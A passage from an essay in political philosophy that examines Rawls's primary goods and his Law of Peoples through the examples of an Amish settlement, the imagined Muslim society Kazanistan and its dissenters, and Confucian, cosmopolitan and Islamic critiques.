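Many believers would also reject Kymlicka's reason for valuing culture, which is that it offers people a good range of options. An Amish mother values her church because she thinks its teaching is true, and she may want her daughter to have fewer options. *Liberalism and the Problem of Cultural Membership* (2015), a critical study of Kymlicka's book, opens with a related remark by the philosopher Charles Larmore, who attributes to Hegel the view that moral conviction comes from the upbringing that forms our sense of self and cannot arise from autonomous decision.

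Kymlicka could answer that the Amish mother can welcome protection for her community without sharing his reasons for it, as in an overlapping consensus. This answer fails when their reasons lead to different policies. *The Problem with Liberalism* quotes Kymlicka's condition that liberals can endorse minority rights only so far as these respect the freedom or autonomy of individuals. A community that limits schooling so that its children will be less likely to leave therefore has one of the weakest claims to the protection he defends.

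### When a community breaks up

Suppose an Amish settlement of 500 people disappears over thirty years. Nobody forces anyone out. The young people take jobs in town, their parents sell the farms, and eventually there are too few members to hold a service. The former members have the same liberties as before, more kinds of work to choose from and perhaps twice the income. They are better off in terms of primary goods, but a woman who stayed until the end may feel she has lost almost everything she cared about.

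Nagel's objection still has force here because Rawls compares people by what each has, and no one can have a shared way of life alone. The bias affects some primary goods more than others. Francis suggests that the rights and liberties are abstract and neutral, whereas opportunities, powers and self-respect depend more on context. The Amish fit this pattern, since liberty of conscience is as valuable to them as to anyone, while wider opportunities helped to empty the settlement.

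Rawls has a good reason not to count the woman's loss as an injustice. She could have a claim to her community's survival only if her neighbours' children had a duty to stay.

His position is weaker when a public decision contributes to the loss. Suppose a county can build a highway through the Amish settlement or across empty land, at the same cost and with the same effect on everyone's income and liberties. An official who looks only at primary goods has no reason to prefer the empty land. Rawls allowed voters to decide such questions by appealing to other values once the essentials of justice are secure, just as they may protect a wilderness for its beauty. The Amish would then depend on enough of their neighbours wanting to save the settlement.

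## What do members of a decent hierarchical society receive under the Law of Peoples?

Members of a decent hierarchical society receive basic human rights, a voice through the group they belong to and a reasoned answer when they object to a policy. They lack equal citizenship, and primary goods are not the standard for judging their institutions. In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls (1999) considers such a society less just than a liberal democracy but would still treat it as an equal in international affairs.

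In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls turns to countries without the kind of liberal constitution that the Amish can fall back on. His subject is the foreign policy of liberal democracies, and he considers nonliberal peoples to check that this policy is reasonable from their point of view too, not to prescribe principles of justice for them. Their members therefore receive the minimum that other countries may insist on, and Rawls believed that a liberal democracy would treat them better.

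### Five types of society

Rawls sorts societies into five types.

1. Liberal peoples live under a reasonably just constitutional democracy.
2. Decent peoples are not liberal, but they keep the peace, respect human rights and give their members a real part in political decisions.
3. Outlaw states wage war for their own advantage or violate human rights.
4. Burdened societies lack the political culture, skills or resources to become liberal or decent without help.
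5. Benevolent absolutisms respect human rights but give their members no meaningful part in political decisions.

Liberal and decent peoples form what Rawls calls the Society of Peoples, whose members follow the same eight principles in dealing with one another. These include keeping treaties, fighting only in self-defence, honouring human rights and helping burdened societies. A country whose king treats his subjects well but never consults them is a benevolent absolutism. It may defend itself against invasion, but it does not qualify for full membership.

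Rawls describes only one kind of decent people in detail, the decent hierarchical society, and leaves room for others.

### What makes a society decent

A decent hierarchical society has to pass two tests, one of which concerns its conduct abroad. It must pursue its aims through trade and diplomacy rather than war, and it may seek influence for its religion in other countries only in ways that respect their independence and the liberties of their people.

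The other test concerns the society's legal system and has three parts. The law must secure human rights for everyone. It must also impose genuine moral duties, so that people obey because the rules make sense to them and not only because they fear punishment. A slave economy fails this part because its slaves work under threat of force. Finally, judges and officials must believe, sincerely and not unreasonably, that the law serves the common good, and they must defend it in public. Rawls says that officials could not reasonably believe this about a system that regularly violated human rights.

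An idea of the common good, in Rawls's sense, takes account of what the society regards as the fundamental interests of all its members. This limits how rulers may pursue a national aim. For example, they may promote piety, but they may not skip consultation or override anyone's rights to do so.

Rawls proposes these tests rather than deducing them from a definition of decency. He expects most, though not all, reasonable citizens of liberal democracies to accept a society that passes them.

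### People as members of groups

Ana, who lives under a hereditary king and thinks people's claims depend on the duties of their station, would find much of this familiar. A decent society can regard people first as members of estates, associations or religious communities, who have whatever rights they need to carry out their duties there, rather than as citizens who each have the same basic rights.

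Rawls says that members of a decent hierarchical society are rational, responsible and able to learn right from wrong as their society understands it. This ability resembles the sense of justice, one of his two moral powers, but nothing in his description corresponds to the other, the power to revise one's conception of the good.

A decent hierarchical society may reject "one person, one vote" on principle. Rawls gives the example of the German philosopher Hegel, who in 1817 criticised a proposed constitution for the kingdom of Württemberg because it gave men the vote on the basis of age and property. Hegel thought a man's standing in civil life came from his office, position or skill in a craft, and that an electorate of separate individuals was just an unorganised collection of people. A decent society might similarly believe that people who vote alone think mostly about their private economic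 interests, while people who speak for a group consider wider ones. Rawls does not present this view as his own.

### Kazanistan

To show that a decent hierarchical society is possible, Rawls imagines a Muslim people called Kazanistan. Kazanistan does not separate religion from the state, and only Muslims can hold the highest political and judicial offices. Members of other religions can worship without fear and have most other civic rights. They can also rise to high command in the armed forces, which the government hopes will strengthen their loyalty. The rulers believe that people are naturally loyal to the country of their birth unless it treats them unfairly. They have not sought an empire, partly because Kazanistan's theologians interpret jihad as a spiritual and moral struggle rather than a military one.

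Rawls did not think such toleration far-fetched. He points out that the Ottoman Empire tolerated Jews and Christians and even invited them to its capital. He credits Kazanistan's rulers with the doctrine, similar to one found in Islam some centuries ago, that God willed the differences between religions and that only God may punish wrong belief.

Kazanistan has a consultation hierarchy, a system of bodies that represent the country's various groups, instead of a parliament chosen by equal citizens. Rawls gives six guidelines for the consultation hierarchy.

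1. The rulers consult all groups.
2. Every member of the people belongs to a group.
3. The body that represents a group includes some of its own members, who know and share its fundamental interests.
4. The rulers weigh what each body says, and officials explain and justify the decision if someone calls on them to do so.
5. The decision follows the country's special priorities, such as being a decent Muslim people that respects its religious minorities.
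6. These priorities fit into an overall scheme of cooperation with explicit and fair terms.

Suppose Elias, a Christian, keeps a shop in Kazanistan, and the government plans to make all shops close on Fridays. He already closes on Sundays, so he would lose one of his six trading days. He can object when the Christians choose their representatives, who then take the objection to an assembly where the government has to reply. Officials may not dismiss the Christians as incompetent to judge. They have to show how the plan fits Kazanistan's idea of the common good, perhaps by arguing that families need a shared day of rest. If this doesn't satisfy the Christians, they may protest again and say why, and the government must give them a fuller reply before the rulers decide.

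So Elias can make the government give reasons, but he cannot force it to change its decision. In *John Rawls on International Justice*, a review of the book, Kreide (2002) observes that political equality in such a society holds between groups, not individuals. She asks what Rawls can mean by a "substantial" political role in a society that does not allow free elections. This slightly overstates the case, because Rawls says in his summary of decency that elected bodies represent the groups. But her question still applies to the rulers, since Rawls describes no election that could remove them.

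Dissent also has to stay within the basic framework of the common good idea of justice. Elias can argue that Friday closing is unfair to Christians, but it is less clear that he can campaign for a secular state. The framework can change, however. Rawls imagines that dissent in Kazanistan has already led to important reforms in women's rights, after judges agreed that the old rules did not fit the country's own idea of the common good. Where a group such as women has long been oppressed, he suggests that most members of the body representing it should be people whose rights were violated.

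The rule that everyone belongs to a group is awkward for people who fit none of them. Rawls does not say who would represent Elias's daughter if she gave up religion. She could leave the country, since he requires a decent society to allow emigration and to help people who want to go, but the right to leave is a poor substitute for being represented if she stays.

### Why primary goods drop out

A society could consult Elias and also judge his situation by his share of primary goods. Rawls does not require it to use that measure, because he still ties the list of primary goods to citizenship. In the 1999 book, they cover people's "basic needs as citizens". If a society does not regard its members as free and equal citizens, Rawls provides no trustee to act for them.

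Rawls uses the original position three times. Trustees for the citizens of a liberal democracy choose principles for its institutions, representatives of liberal peoples choose principles for international relations, and representatives of decent peoples then consider the same international principles. He never uses it to choose the domestic institutions of a decent society. He explains that the parties in the original position are equals, so using it for domestic justice is a liberal idea that does not apply to a hierarchical regime. He adds that he never meant his principles for a liberal democracy to apply to churches, universities or the basic institutions of every society.

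Elias therefore appears in the argument only as part of Kazanistan. Its representative does not know how large or strong the country is, and tries to secure its independence, its safety, the human rights and good of its people, and the benefits of trade. Rawls argues that such a representative would accept the same eight principles as a liberal people would. He sees nothing inconsistent in treating Kazanistan as the equal of other peoples even though it does not treat its own members as equals. He compares this to a government that might consult the Catholic and Congregational churches on equal terms, although only the Catholic Church has a hierarchy.

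Rawls could have given primary goods a worldwide role by imagining a single original position with a trustee for every human being, as some of his followers wanted. In *The Law of Peoples*, the essay he later expanded into the book, Rawls (1993) objected that this would treat everyone as free and equal regardless of their culture, which would make the basis of the Law of Peoples too narrow. In the book, he restates the objection by saying that a worldwide original position assumes from the start that only a liberal society is acceptable. He thinks one has to work out the principles of foreign policy before deciding that.

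Suppose Kazanistan can choose between two tax systems. The poorest families would have 9,000 a year under the first and 12,000 under the second, and 6,000 covers subsistence and basic security. A democracy governed by Rawls's two principles would have to choose the second if the choice did not affect liberties or opportunities. Other liberal theories that Rawls considers reasonable are less strict, but they all require that every citizen have enough primary goods to make good use of their freedoms. As a decent society, Kazanistan may choose the first system and spend the difference on religious schools, provided it consults its groups and answers their objections.

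### Item by item

Some of Kazanistan's guarantees overlap with the list of primary goods. The table shows each basic liberty separately because Kazanistan protects some much better than others.

| Primary good | What a free and equal citizen can claim | What Kazanistan guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty of conscience | The same liberty for every faith and for none | Worship without fear, though Islam has privileges |
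| Political liberties and free speech | An equal vote and freedom to criticise the government | Representation through a group, and answers to dissent |
| Integrity of the person and the rule of law | Full and equal protection | Life and security, and similar treatment of similar cases |
| Free movement and choice of occupation | Free choice among varied opportunities | No slavery, serfdom or forced occupation, and a right to emigrate |
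| Access to offices | Fair equality of opportunity for all offices | Military command open to everyone, but the highest political and judicial offices only to Muslims |
| Income and wealth | Under Rawls's two principles, the best workable position for the least advantaged | Subsistence, minimum economic security and personal property |
| Social bases of self-respect | Public recognition as an equal citizen | No treatment of minorities as inferior in public or social life |

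The gap between what members of a decent hierarchical society receive and what liberal citizens receive is smallest for the integrity of the person. Nobody in Kazanistan may enslave Elias or take his house without legal grounds. The gap is widest for political power, and religion is only part of the reason. Elias cannot become one of the country's rulers because he is not Muslim, but his Muslim neighbour, who in principle could, has no equal vote for them either.

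Some of the guarantees are weaker than they sound. Freedom from forced occupation means that no one can order Elias's daughter to become a nurse, but custom or law may still keep her out of engineering because she is a woman. Formal equality requires officials only to treat similar cases alike. They can meet this requirement while appointing only Muslims as senior judges, as long as they apply the rule consistently, because the rule makes religion a relevant difference.

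### How short is the list of human rights?

In the main text Rawls names four human rights: life, liberty, personal property and formal equality. The right to life includes subsistence and security. The right to liberty covers freedom from slavery, serfdom and forced occupation, and enough liberty of conscience to ensure freedom of religion and thought. Elsewhere in the book he says that human rights also protect ethnic groups from mass murder and genocide.

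Kreide correctly calls the list considerably shorter than the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but a footnote makes it longer than the four headings suggest. Rawls accepts Articles 3 to 18 of the Declaration, 16 of its 30 articles, as human rights proper, subject to some questions of interpretation. They include free movement within a country, equal rights in marriage and the freedom to change one's religion. If we take the footnote at face value, Elias's Muslim neighbour may become a Christian, and his daughter has the same rights in marriage as her husband. But Rawls does not discuss conversion when he describes Kazanistan, and "questions of interpretation" leaves a government some room to disagree.

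The range ends just before the articles on free expression, assembly and association, and participation in government through equal suffrage. It also leaves out Article 23, which covers free choice of employment. Rawls describes Article 1, which states that everyone is born free and equal in dignity and rights, as a liberal aspiration. So the rights that the footnote leaves out are largely the ones that separate Kazanistan from a democracy.

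These human rights bind every government, including those of outlaw states, whether or not local people support them. If a society respects them, other peoples have no justification for imposing sanctions on it or invading it. Rawls says these rights are not "politically parochial", and he tries to justify them without liberal ideas. He does not base them on the equal worth of human beings, or on moral and intellectual powers that entitle people to rights, because he thinks many decent peoples might reject such arguments as Western. Human rights therefore need a different foundation from primary goods.

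Rawls argues that any system of social cooperation has to respect these rights, because without them people are not cooperating but obeying commands under threat of force. This is a good argument against slavery, but it less obviously protects a small sect, since a country that bans one can still have the willing cooperation of everybody else. Rawls can reply that the law has to impose genuine moral duties on everyone in the territory, and that members of a banned sect have little reason to see the ban as more than force. That reply is fair, but it relies on his claim that a decent legal system has to make sense to all its members, however few disagree.

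### The money that every liberty needs

Rawls keeps one part of his 1971 case for primary goods in another footnote, where he explains why the right to life includes a minimum of economic security. He says people can make sensible use of liberties "of whatever kind", or of their property, only if they have all-purpose economic means. This reason does not depend on equal citizenship. Elias needs money to repair his church and travel to the assembly, just as a voter in Ohio needs money to get to a political meeting.

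However, the argument supports only a minimum, not a fair share, and even the size of that minimum may depend on the society. Rawls defines basic needs as roughly what people must have to take advantage of the rights, liberties and opportunities of their own society. A country that offers fewer of these could therefore meet its members' basic needs with less. For example, if Elias is not allowed to hold an office, his basic needs do not include the means to seek it.

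Rawls also continues to use primary goods as a measure. He suggests using them to estimate the wealth of liberal and decent countries, and to determine when a people has met its basic needs and can manage without aid. Wealthier peoples have a duty to help a burdened society only until it becomes liberal or decent, even if it is still fairly poor. Kreide objects that a society on its way to democracy would get help towards a decent standard of living for all, while one on its way to a hierarchy might not. Rawls does require subsistence and basic security in both, but above that level her objection is sound, because he sets no standard for how a decent society shares its income.

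Members also receive some of the social bases of self-respect. Rawls warns that decent societies, like liberal ones, have to guard against conventions that make people of lower rank show deference, since these may unjustly wound their self-respect. He does not explain how far a society can avoid such conventions while reserving its highest offices for members of one religion.

### From "just" to "decent"

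In the 1993 essay Rawls called these societies "well-ordered hierarchical societies" and described them as just. He did not yet call them "decent" or mention Kazanistan. He was more critical in the 1999 book, where he wrote that a decent society does not treat its own members justly as free and equal citizens, and that he did not consider Kazanistan perfectly just. He had called the religious and philosophical doctrines of such societies "not unreasonable" in 1993, but in the book he called them only "not fully unreasonable", because they deny some people an equal liberty of conscience.

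Rawls also changed the role of human rights in his argument. In 1993 he tried to show that a society would respect them if its law imposed genuine duties and its officials sincerely and reasonably believed that the law served the common good. In the book he makes respect for human rights part of the test of decency, so a government can no longer defend its claim to decency by disputing whether human rights follow from its idea of the common good.

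It is harder to say whether members gained any rights between the 1993 essay and the 1999 book. In the essay, Rawls states plainly that individuals in a hierarchical society do not have free speech as people in a liberal society do. The book omits this sentence but adds no general right of free speech. Rawls included freedom of association in his 1993 list of human rights but does not name it in the main list of 1999. On the other hand, the book explains how dissenters can renew a protest and adds the proposal about representing women.

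The book also lists eight principles for relations among peoples, while the essay listed seven. According to Kreide, the new one is the duty to assist burdened societies. Rawls had already accepted such a duty in 1993 but had not included it in the list.

### Is the Law of Peoples ethnocentric?

Rawls developed the Law of Peoples from liberal ideas, which invites the charge that it is merely Western. He answers in the book's conclusion that whether it is depends on its content, not its origin. Liberal peoples have to start from their own convictions, after checking them for bias as well as they can. They avoid ethnocentrism if they ask of other peoples only what those peoples can reasonably grant without accepting an inferior position. Rawls thinks the Law of Peoples meets this condition, because it requires Kazanistan to deal with other peoples as equals but not to give up its established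 religion or adopt liberal institutions. He says that no people can dismiss this requirement as a Western idea, since no people could reasonably expect any other relationship.

But Kazanistan's agreement is weaker evidence for this answer than it may seem. Rawls invented the country, and he counts a society as decent only if it keeps the peace and respects human rights, so we should expect decent societies to accept principles that require both. An empire that believed it had a duty to spread the true faith by conquest would reject them. Rawls admits this and says no argument will convince everyone.

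Kreide wonders whether even the shortened list presupposes too much, since it still requires individual freedoms and political participation. A ruler might protect his subjects' lives and property and let them worship as they like, but see no reason to answer their objections. Rawls would not accept that country as a full member of the Society of Peoples, and the ruler could fairly ask why consultation is less foreign to him than elections.

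Rawls's reply to the charge of ethnocentrism defends only the rules among peoples and the human rights included in those rules. It does not show that Kazanistan has reason to accept equal liberties or to open its highest offices to everyone. He answers the charge partly by no longer asking nonliberal societies to accept the full list of primary goods.

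## Does tolerating decent societies abandon the people who live in them?

Tolerating decent societies partly abandons the people who live in them. Rawls lets people in liberal democracies judge that a decent society treats its members unjustly, but he asks their governments to respect that society as an equal and not to press it to change. His reasons are strong arguments against invasion and sanctions but weaker ones against criticism. Following them would also leave a dissenter who wants the full list of primary goods with little official support from abroad.

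Suppose Mariam, the daughter of the Christian shopkeeper Elias, wants to be an engineer, but custom in Kazanistan reserves that work for men. She also thinks that Christians should be able to become senior judges and that everyone should have an equal vote. If primary goods matter to everyone, Kazanistan wrongs Mariam by withholding some of them, and a democracy that treats Kazanistan as a member in good standing seems to condone the wrong. If they matter only to people who already live as free and equal citizens, which Mariam does not, it is unclear what supports her demands apart from her making them.

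### Unjust, open to criticism, open to coercion

Judging Kazanistan unjust does not settle whether outsiders may criticise it, and permission to criticise it does not imply permission to coerce it. Rawls accepts that it is unjust, writing that a world of liberal and decent peoples is not fully just by liberal principles. But he rejects the inference that nonliberal societies are therefore always proper targets for political, economic or military sanctions.

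The political philosopher Kok-Chor Tan (2005), in *International Toleration*, also separates judging a society from enforcing that judgment, but he wants liberal governments to do much more than Rawls allows. He defends a cosmopolitan view, on which individuals, not peoples, ultimately matter and only liberal societies deserve full standing.

| What outsiders might do | Rawls | Tan |
|---|---|---|
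| Judge that Kazanistan is not fully just | Yes | Yes |
| Campaign for reform as private citizens | Yes | Yes |
| Criticise Kazanistan as a government | No | Yes |
| Deny it full standing among peoples | No | Yes |
| Pay it to adopt liberal reforms | Not as government policy | Yes |
| Impose trade penalties | No | Sometimes |
| Invade | No | Only if the invasion passes the usual tests for a just war |

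Tan expects that few wars to spread liberal rights would pass those tests, which include last resort, a reasonable chance of success and harm in proportion to the good achieved. So he and Rawls agree about most uses of force. Tan overstates their disagreement when he says Rawls leaves no philosophical basis for criticising decent peoples, since Rawls criticises them himself. They disagree about what governments and international institutions may do.

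### Rawls's case for official restraint

Rawls gives two main reasons for restraint. One is mutual respect among peoples. He thinks that if democracies treated Kazanistan as inferior, its people could become bitter, and both individuals and the nation could lose self-respect. He adds that it is good for people to be attached to their own culture and take part in its public life.

The other reason is that, Rawls believes, decent societies can reform in their own way and respect from abroad encourages them to. A liberal people that thinks its institutions are better should have confidence in them, because a decent people may come to see their advantages for itself.

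Mariam's three demands would fare differently under reform from within. She could argue for women engineers by appealing to Kazanistan's own idea of the common good, as the women's rights reformers in Rawls's example did. Opening the senior courts to Christians would be harder, because the country's declared priorities include the privileges of Islam. An equal vote would replace the consultation hierarchy, and Rawls protects dissent only within the basic framework of the common good idea. Tan finds it paradoxical that a dissenter must object through the hierarchy she objects to. In his example, women who question their subordinate position may do so only through male heads of households or religious leaders. Rawls's suggestion that members of an oppressed group should hold most seats on the body representing them would help these women, but it would not give Mariam an equal vote.

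Rawls only conjectures that official respect brings reform faster than official criticism, and whether it does is an empirical question. Tan agrees that foreign military action can strengthen the opponents of reform. It is less clear that a public statement in favour of equal votes would do so, although rulers could use one to portray Mariam as a foreign agent. Criticism also doesn't have to express contempt. Rawls requires Kazanistan's officials to answer a shopkeeper's objections on their merits, and they could presumably answer a foreign minister's in the same way.

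### Does Rawls use one standard at home and another abroad?

A liberal state leaves the Amish free to run their church, but it would not let a Christian party reserve the presidency for Christians. In his *Critical Notice* (2001) of *The Law of Peoples*, Tan objects that Rawls drops this limit in foreign policy, asking liberals to tolerate nonliberal politics abroad when at home they tolerate only nonliberal religions and philosophies. Tan made an earlier version of this objection in *Liberal toleration in Rawls's Law of Peoples* (1998), where he blamed political liberalism's idea of toleration itself and not just its extension to foreign policy.

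Tan also points out that leaving a church is much easier than leaving a country. A woman who leaves the Amish keeps her citizenship, her vote and the protection of the courts. If Mariam leaves Kazanistan, she gives up her country, and no other country has a duty to admit her. She could not claim asylum either, because a decent society by definition does not persecute its members.

Rawls anticipated part of this objection. He replied that many rights, such as the right to marry, need a willing partner. So a right to emigrate can be real even if no particular country has to accept Mariam. But Rawls says that a decent society must let people leave partly because its religious freedom may be unequal. Unlike the right to marry, then, the right to emigrate is meant to remedy another disadvantage, and it may fail the people who need it most if no country will take them.

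Some defenders think Rawls applies the same standard in both places. *Rawls, reasonableness, and international toleration* treats decent peoples as agents to whom liberals owe a justification they can accept. In *Being Liberal Abroad*, Margaret Jenkins (2005) argues that Rawls's concern for peoples is ultimately a concern for persons. He wants principles that individuals can endorse, including those who belong to nonliberal political projects, so using political power to push liberal reforms on them may itself be illiberal.

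This explains well why a democracy should not try to run Kazanistan from outside, but it does less to rule out criticism. Fellow citizens owe one another acceptable reasons because they make laws that bind one another, but a foreign minister who says that Kazanistan should let Christians become senior judges binds nobody. The argument also depends on individuals endorsing their society's political life. Jenkins acknowledges that people who reject the common good idea itself can only emigrate.

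Each side accuses the other of assuming what it needs to prove. Rawls says that until we have worked out principles for foreign policy, we cannot know that nonliberal societies deserve sanctions. The American political theorist Charles Beitz, whose argument Tan reports, replies that we cannot know in advance that they deserve toleration either, since a theory of justice is supposed to settle that. Beitz is right about the logic, so Rawls needs his further claims about respect and reform, and these support some kinds of restraint better than others.

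### How much inequality does decency permit?

The American philosopher Allen Buchanan, quoted in Herr (2022), *Overlapping consensus view of human rights*, objects that Rawls's standard is compatible with regimes that are "very deeply and arbitrarily inegalitarian". "Arbitrarily" is too strong, because officials in a decent society have to defend their decisions in public. But they can give reasons for a very deep inequality, and Rawls sets no limit on how deep it may be once the society respects human rights.

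Some writers hold that only full democratic rights can prevent violations of human rights, and Rawls conceded that they might be right. He wanted to show that a decent hierarchical society is conceivable, not that any exists. If those writers are right, a real country that resembled Kazanistan would not remain decent for long, and Rawls's case for tolerating it would no longer apply.

The legal philosopher John Tasioulas (2002), in *From Utopia to Kazanistan*, criticises Rawls's minimal list of human rights and sees despair in the thought that Kazanistan is the best we can realistically hope for. Rawls has a reason to keep the list short. Grave violations of these rights can justify armed intervention, so a long list would give powerful states more pretexts for war. But this supports limiting only the rights that outsiders may enforce. A government could use a short list to decide when to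 intervene and a longer one to decide what to criticise.

Martha Nussbaum, an American philosopher, asks why a border should change what women can claim. Liberal principles would forbid a province of a democracy from barring women from its highest offices. If that province became independent, protected the short list of rights and consulted its women, Rawls would have other countries accept it as an equal even if it kept the ban. Nussbaum sees no obstacle to justifying the same basic entitlements for everyone in the world, though she treats how to put them into practice as a separate question.

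In *What Self-Governing Peoples Owe to One Another* (2004), the American political theorist Stephen Macedo replies that forming a state changes people's responsibilities to one another. Its members make binding laws for one another, collect taxes, punish crimes and may send the young to war. Americans, for example, take responsibility for what happens in Mississippi in a way that they do not for what happens in Chihuahua. Macedo bases the case for respect on this collective self-government, not on the diversity of the world's cultures. He argues that Rawls's tests are demanding, because rulers have to listen and respond to minorities and dissenters, and that if a people that meets them goes wrong, the mistake is "theirs to make".

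Macedo gives the democracy a good reason to stop governing its former province, but no reason to think that the women's claims ended when the province became independent. "Theirs" is also the wrong word for people who may object to decisions but not make them. In *The Incoherence Between Rawls's Theories of Justice* (2004), Thomas Pogge makes the related point, in reply to Macedo, that even in a world of decent and liberal societies, people at the bottom of a hierarchy may have to live with decisions they had no part in making.

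Macedo adds that women in traditional but modernising societies often want to keep their traditions while improving their position, and may not welcome outsiders who demand that they choose between the two. He also notes that democracies disagree among themselves about basic justice. Germany, for example, bans parties that oppose its constitution, while the United States protects them. This disagreement gives liberals a reason to be modest about the details of their own arrangements, but it does little to justify tolerating a rule that bars all Christians from senior judgeships.

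### People who accept their place

Some critics doubt that people who accept an unequal position do so freely. Tan says that if nobody in a hierarchical society dissents, outsiders may reasonably suspect indoctrination. Herr thinks such suspicions often rest on the prejudice that anyone who does not see herself as a free and equal citizen must have been brainwashed.

Herr defends Rawls's picture of people in decent societies as primarily members of groups, whom she calls "moral group members". She cites research in psychology and other social sciences suggesting that humans evolved to identify with groups, so there is nothing abnormal about seeing oneself this way. She recognises that this does not make every group worth tolerating, and she uses ethnographies of Islamist women in Egypt and Morocco to show that group members can think and act for themselves.

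Women in Egypt joined a movement for Islamic education and began to teach in mosques, where they held public meetings for the first time in the country's history. They taught only other women, did not challenge men's authority within Islamist organisations, and trained themselves in virtues such as modesty and humility. Herr argues that they chose this discipline to become the people they wanted to be.

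In 1992, feminists in Morocco launched a mass petition to change the country's sharia-based family law. Islamist women opposed them but did not defend everything men did in the name of Islam. They argued that the Quran and the example of the Prophet make women equal members of the faith community, and that women's role as educators entitles them to take part in public life.

These cases count strongly against the claim that women who embrace a nonliberal doctrine cannot be thinking for themselves. They don't show that Egypt or Morocco was a decent society, and Herr does not say they were. The feminists who organised the Moroccan petition were also Moroccan women, and defending the women who opposed them does not answer their demands. Herr concentrates on members who accept their society's doctrine because she thinks Rawls dealt adequately with dissenters when he described Kazanistan, but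 Mariam has reason to disagree.

Herr also argues that Muslims can support the short list of human rights for Islamic reasons, as part of an overlapping consensus. She draws on the legal scholar Khaled Abou El Fadl, who finds a basis for individual rights in the protection that premodern Muslim jurists gave to religion, life, intellect, lineage or honour, and property. Herr admits that the classical texts contain no full doctrine of human rights and that the argument needs modern interpretation. Even then, the freedom of belief she describes does not cover public attempts to convert others.

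If Herr is right, the justification for the short list is less parochial than the one for the full list of primary goods, because a Muslim can accept it without first adopting the idea of the free and equal citizen. But she concedes that the same method will not support rights that depend on the value of individual autonomy. The short list gives Mariam protection against persecution but doesn't help her argue for an equal vote.

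### A trustee for every human being

Beitz and Pogge wanted a global original position, which Rawls rejected. In it, no trustee knows which country their client lives in. In passages that Tan quotes, both judge institutions by the position of the world's least advantaged people. Mariam's liberties and income would then count as much as an Ohio voter's.

Rawls objects that this assumes free and equal citizenship from the start. Tan replies that any person surely has an interest in being free to form, pursue and revise a conception of the good. Ana, the loyal subject of a hereditary king, might deny that she has any interest in revising hers. A global original position cannot settle that disagreement, because its trustees must know what their clients need before they can choose anything. It can only show what follows if primary goods matter to everyone.

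Pogge also raises an objection within Rawls's own set-up, where the parties represent peoples. He asks why representatives of liberal peoples would settle for a human rights principle without free speech or democratic rights, when their own societies value both. Tan reports the Rawls scholar Samuel Freeman's reply that these representatives care only about justice in their own societies, so they need other countries to be peaceful and decent, but not liberal. The reply is sound, but it also shows how little the set-up represents Mariam, since only Kazanistan's representative speaks for her.

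Yusheng Tan (2024) makes the opposite complaint about the same procedure in *The Dilemma of Realistic Utopia*. He argues that it violates equality between peoples because liberal peoples choose the principles first and decent peoples can then only accept or reject them. Giving decent peoples a larger part in writing the terms might satisfy him, but it would not help Mariam unless Kazanistan's representative also had to consider her interests as an individual.

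Pogge objects that only the interests of individuals count in Rawls's theory for a single society, while the parties in his international theory give those interests no independent weight. He suggests a way to give them weight without a trustee for every person. Liberal and decent societies both claim to care about the good of their members, so the parties could give some weight to interests that both kinds of society recognise, such as people's economic position. Pogge thinks they would then prefer trade rules that reduce inequality between countries. According to United Nations figures he cites, the fifth of humanity in the richest countries had 30 times the income of the fifth in the poorest in 1960, and 74 times in 1997.

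Macedo doubts that primary goods are a good measure for comparing countries. Within the United States we can assume that citizens generally want more income, but a whole people may decide that it has enough. If France has a lower income than the United States because it chose more leisure and social services, we cannot conclude that it is worse off overall. This is a fair objection to ranking those two countries by income, but it has much less force for countries whose members are poor and never chose to be. Their need is no smaller when their country's bad decisions caused their poverty, and Tan reports that Beitz compares them to children who suffer for their parents' bad decisions.

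Pogge's proposal is promising because it starts from a good that decent societies also value, but for that reason it covers only some of the primary goods. Better trade rules might raise Elias's income, but they would not give his daughter a vote. Kazanistan could also withhold the extra money from its poorest members once it had met their basic needs.

### What supports the dissenter?

Mariam's case does not require everyone to want primary goods. Tan stresses that cosmopolitans do not ask all individuals to regard themselves as free and equal. If Kazanistan introduced equal votes, her neighbours could choose not to vote. But some of them value living in a country where the highest offices are reserved for Muslims, and they would lose that guarantee.

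It is also not enough that Mariam wants a vote, since people want many things that nobody owes them. She needs a moral claim that one could also put to Ana, namely that people expected to obey the law are owed an equal say in making it. That claim can be true in Kazanistan even if most people there reject it. Rawls kept claims of this kind out of the Law of Peoples, but he comes close to one when he says that a decent society does not treat its own members justly as free and equal citizens. A liberal government could say this publicly and still leave the decision to Kazanistan.

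## How do Confucian, African and Islamic thinkers judge liberties and opportunities?

Few Confucian, African and Islamic thinkers who have examined liberal ideas reject liberties and opportunities outright. Many accept freedom of conscience, personal security and open access to offices for reasons that do not depend on the idea of citizens as free and equal. They disagree more with Rawls and with one another about whether everyone should have an equal vote and how far duties to family and community may limit a person's choices.

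When Rawls imagined Kazanistan, he had to guess what thoughtful members of a nonliberal society would say about their institutions. Confucian, African and Islamic thinkers have stated their own views, though none of them represents a whole civilisation. For example, the early Confucians Mencius and Xunzi disagreed about human nature more than 2,000 years ago, and their modern readers disagree about elections.

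### Rejecting a good, ranking it lower or accepting it for other reasons

Suppose a government proposes to guarantee free choice of occupation. One villager rejects this good because he thinks a potter's son ought to be a potter. His sister values it but ranks it below a son's duty to support his parents. Their neighbour accepts it, but for a different reason from Rawls's: she believes that God gave people different talents and wants people to use them.

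If many people reject a primary good, it is hard to argue that it helps with almost any aim. If they rank it lower than Rawls does, it may still belong on his list, but his order of priority looks parochial. If they accept it for their own reasons, they challenge only his justification, which an overlapping consensus does not require everyone to share.

### Virtue, family and a fair start

Ruiping Fan, a philosopher in Hong Kong, makes one of the bluntest Confucian criticisms of Rawls. In *Reconstructionist Confucianism* (2010), he argues that the accounts of human goods and social justice that prevail in the individualist West are too thin to guide a life of virtue. Rawls treats justice as the distribution of instrumental goods, whereas Fan's Confucians pursue virtues worth having in themselves. They also value harmony above equality, and harmony requires people to treat a parent, a friend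 and a stranger differently.

Mei and Hua are two equally able girls. Mei's parents give up their holidays for ten years to pay for tutors, and she becomes a judge, while Hua's parents can't afford tutors, and she becomes a clerk. To secure fair equality of opportunity, Rawls would want better public schools for Hua and would worry about how much Mei's family can buy. Someone who puts family virtue first sees Mei's parents as a model and will resist any policy that makes their sacrifice pointless.

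Rawls can accept part of Fan's criticism. He never claimed that income or office makes a life good, and he left people free to use both to pursue virtue. Mei, for example, can spend her salary on supporting her parents in old age. Fan's objection has more force against using the list as a public standard, because a state that judges its policies only by primary goods ignores whether they make people better sons and daughters. Fan does not reject money or opportunity, but he ranks them below virtue and wants the state to do the same.

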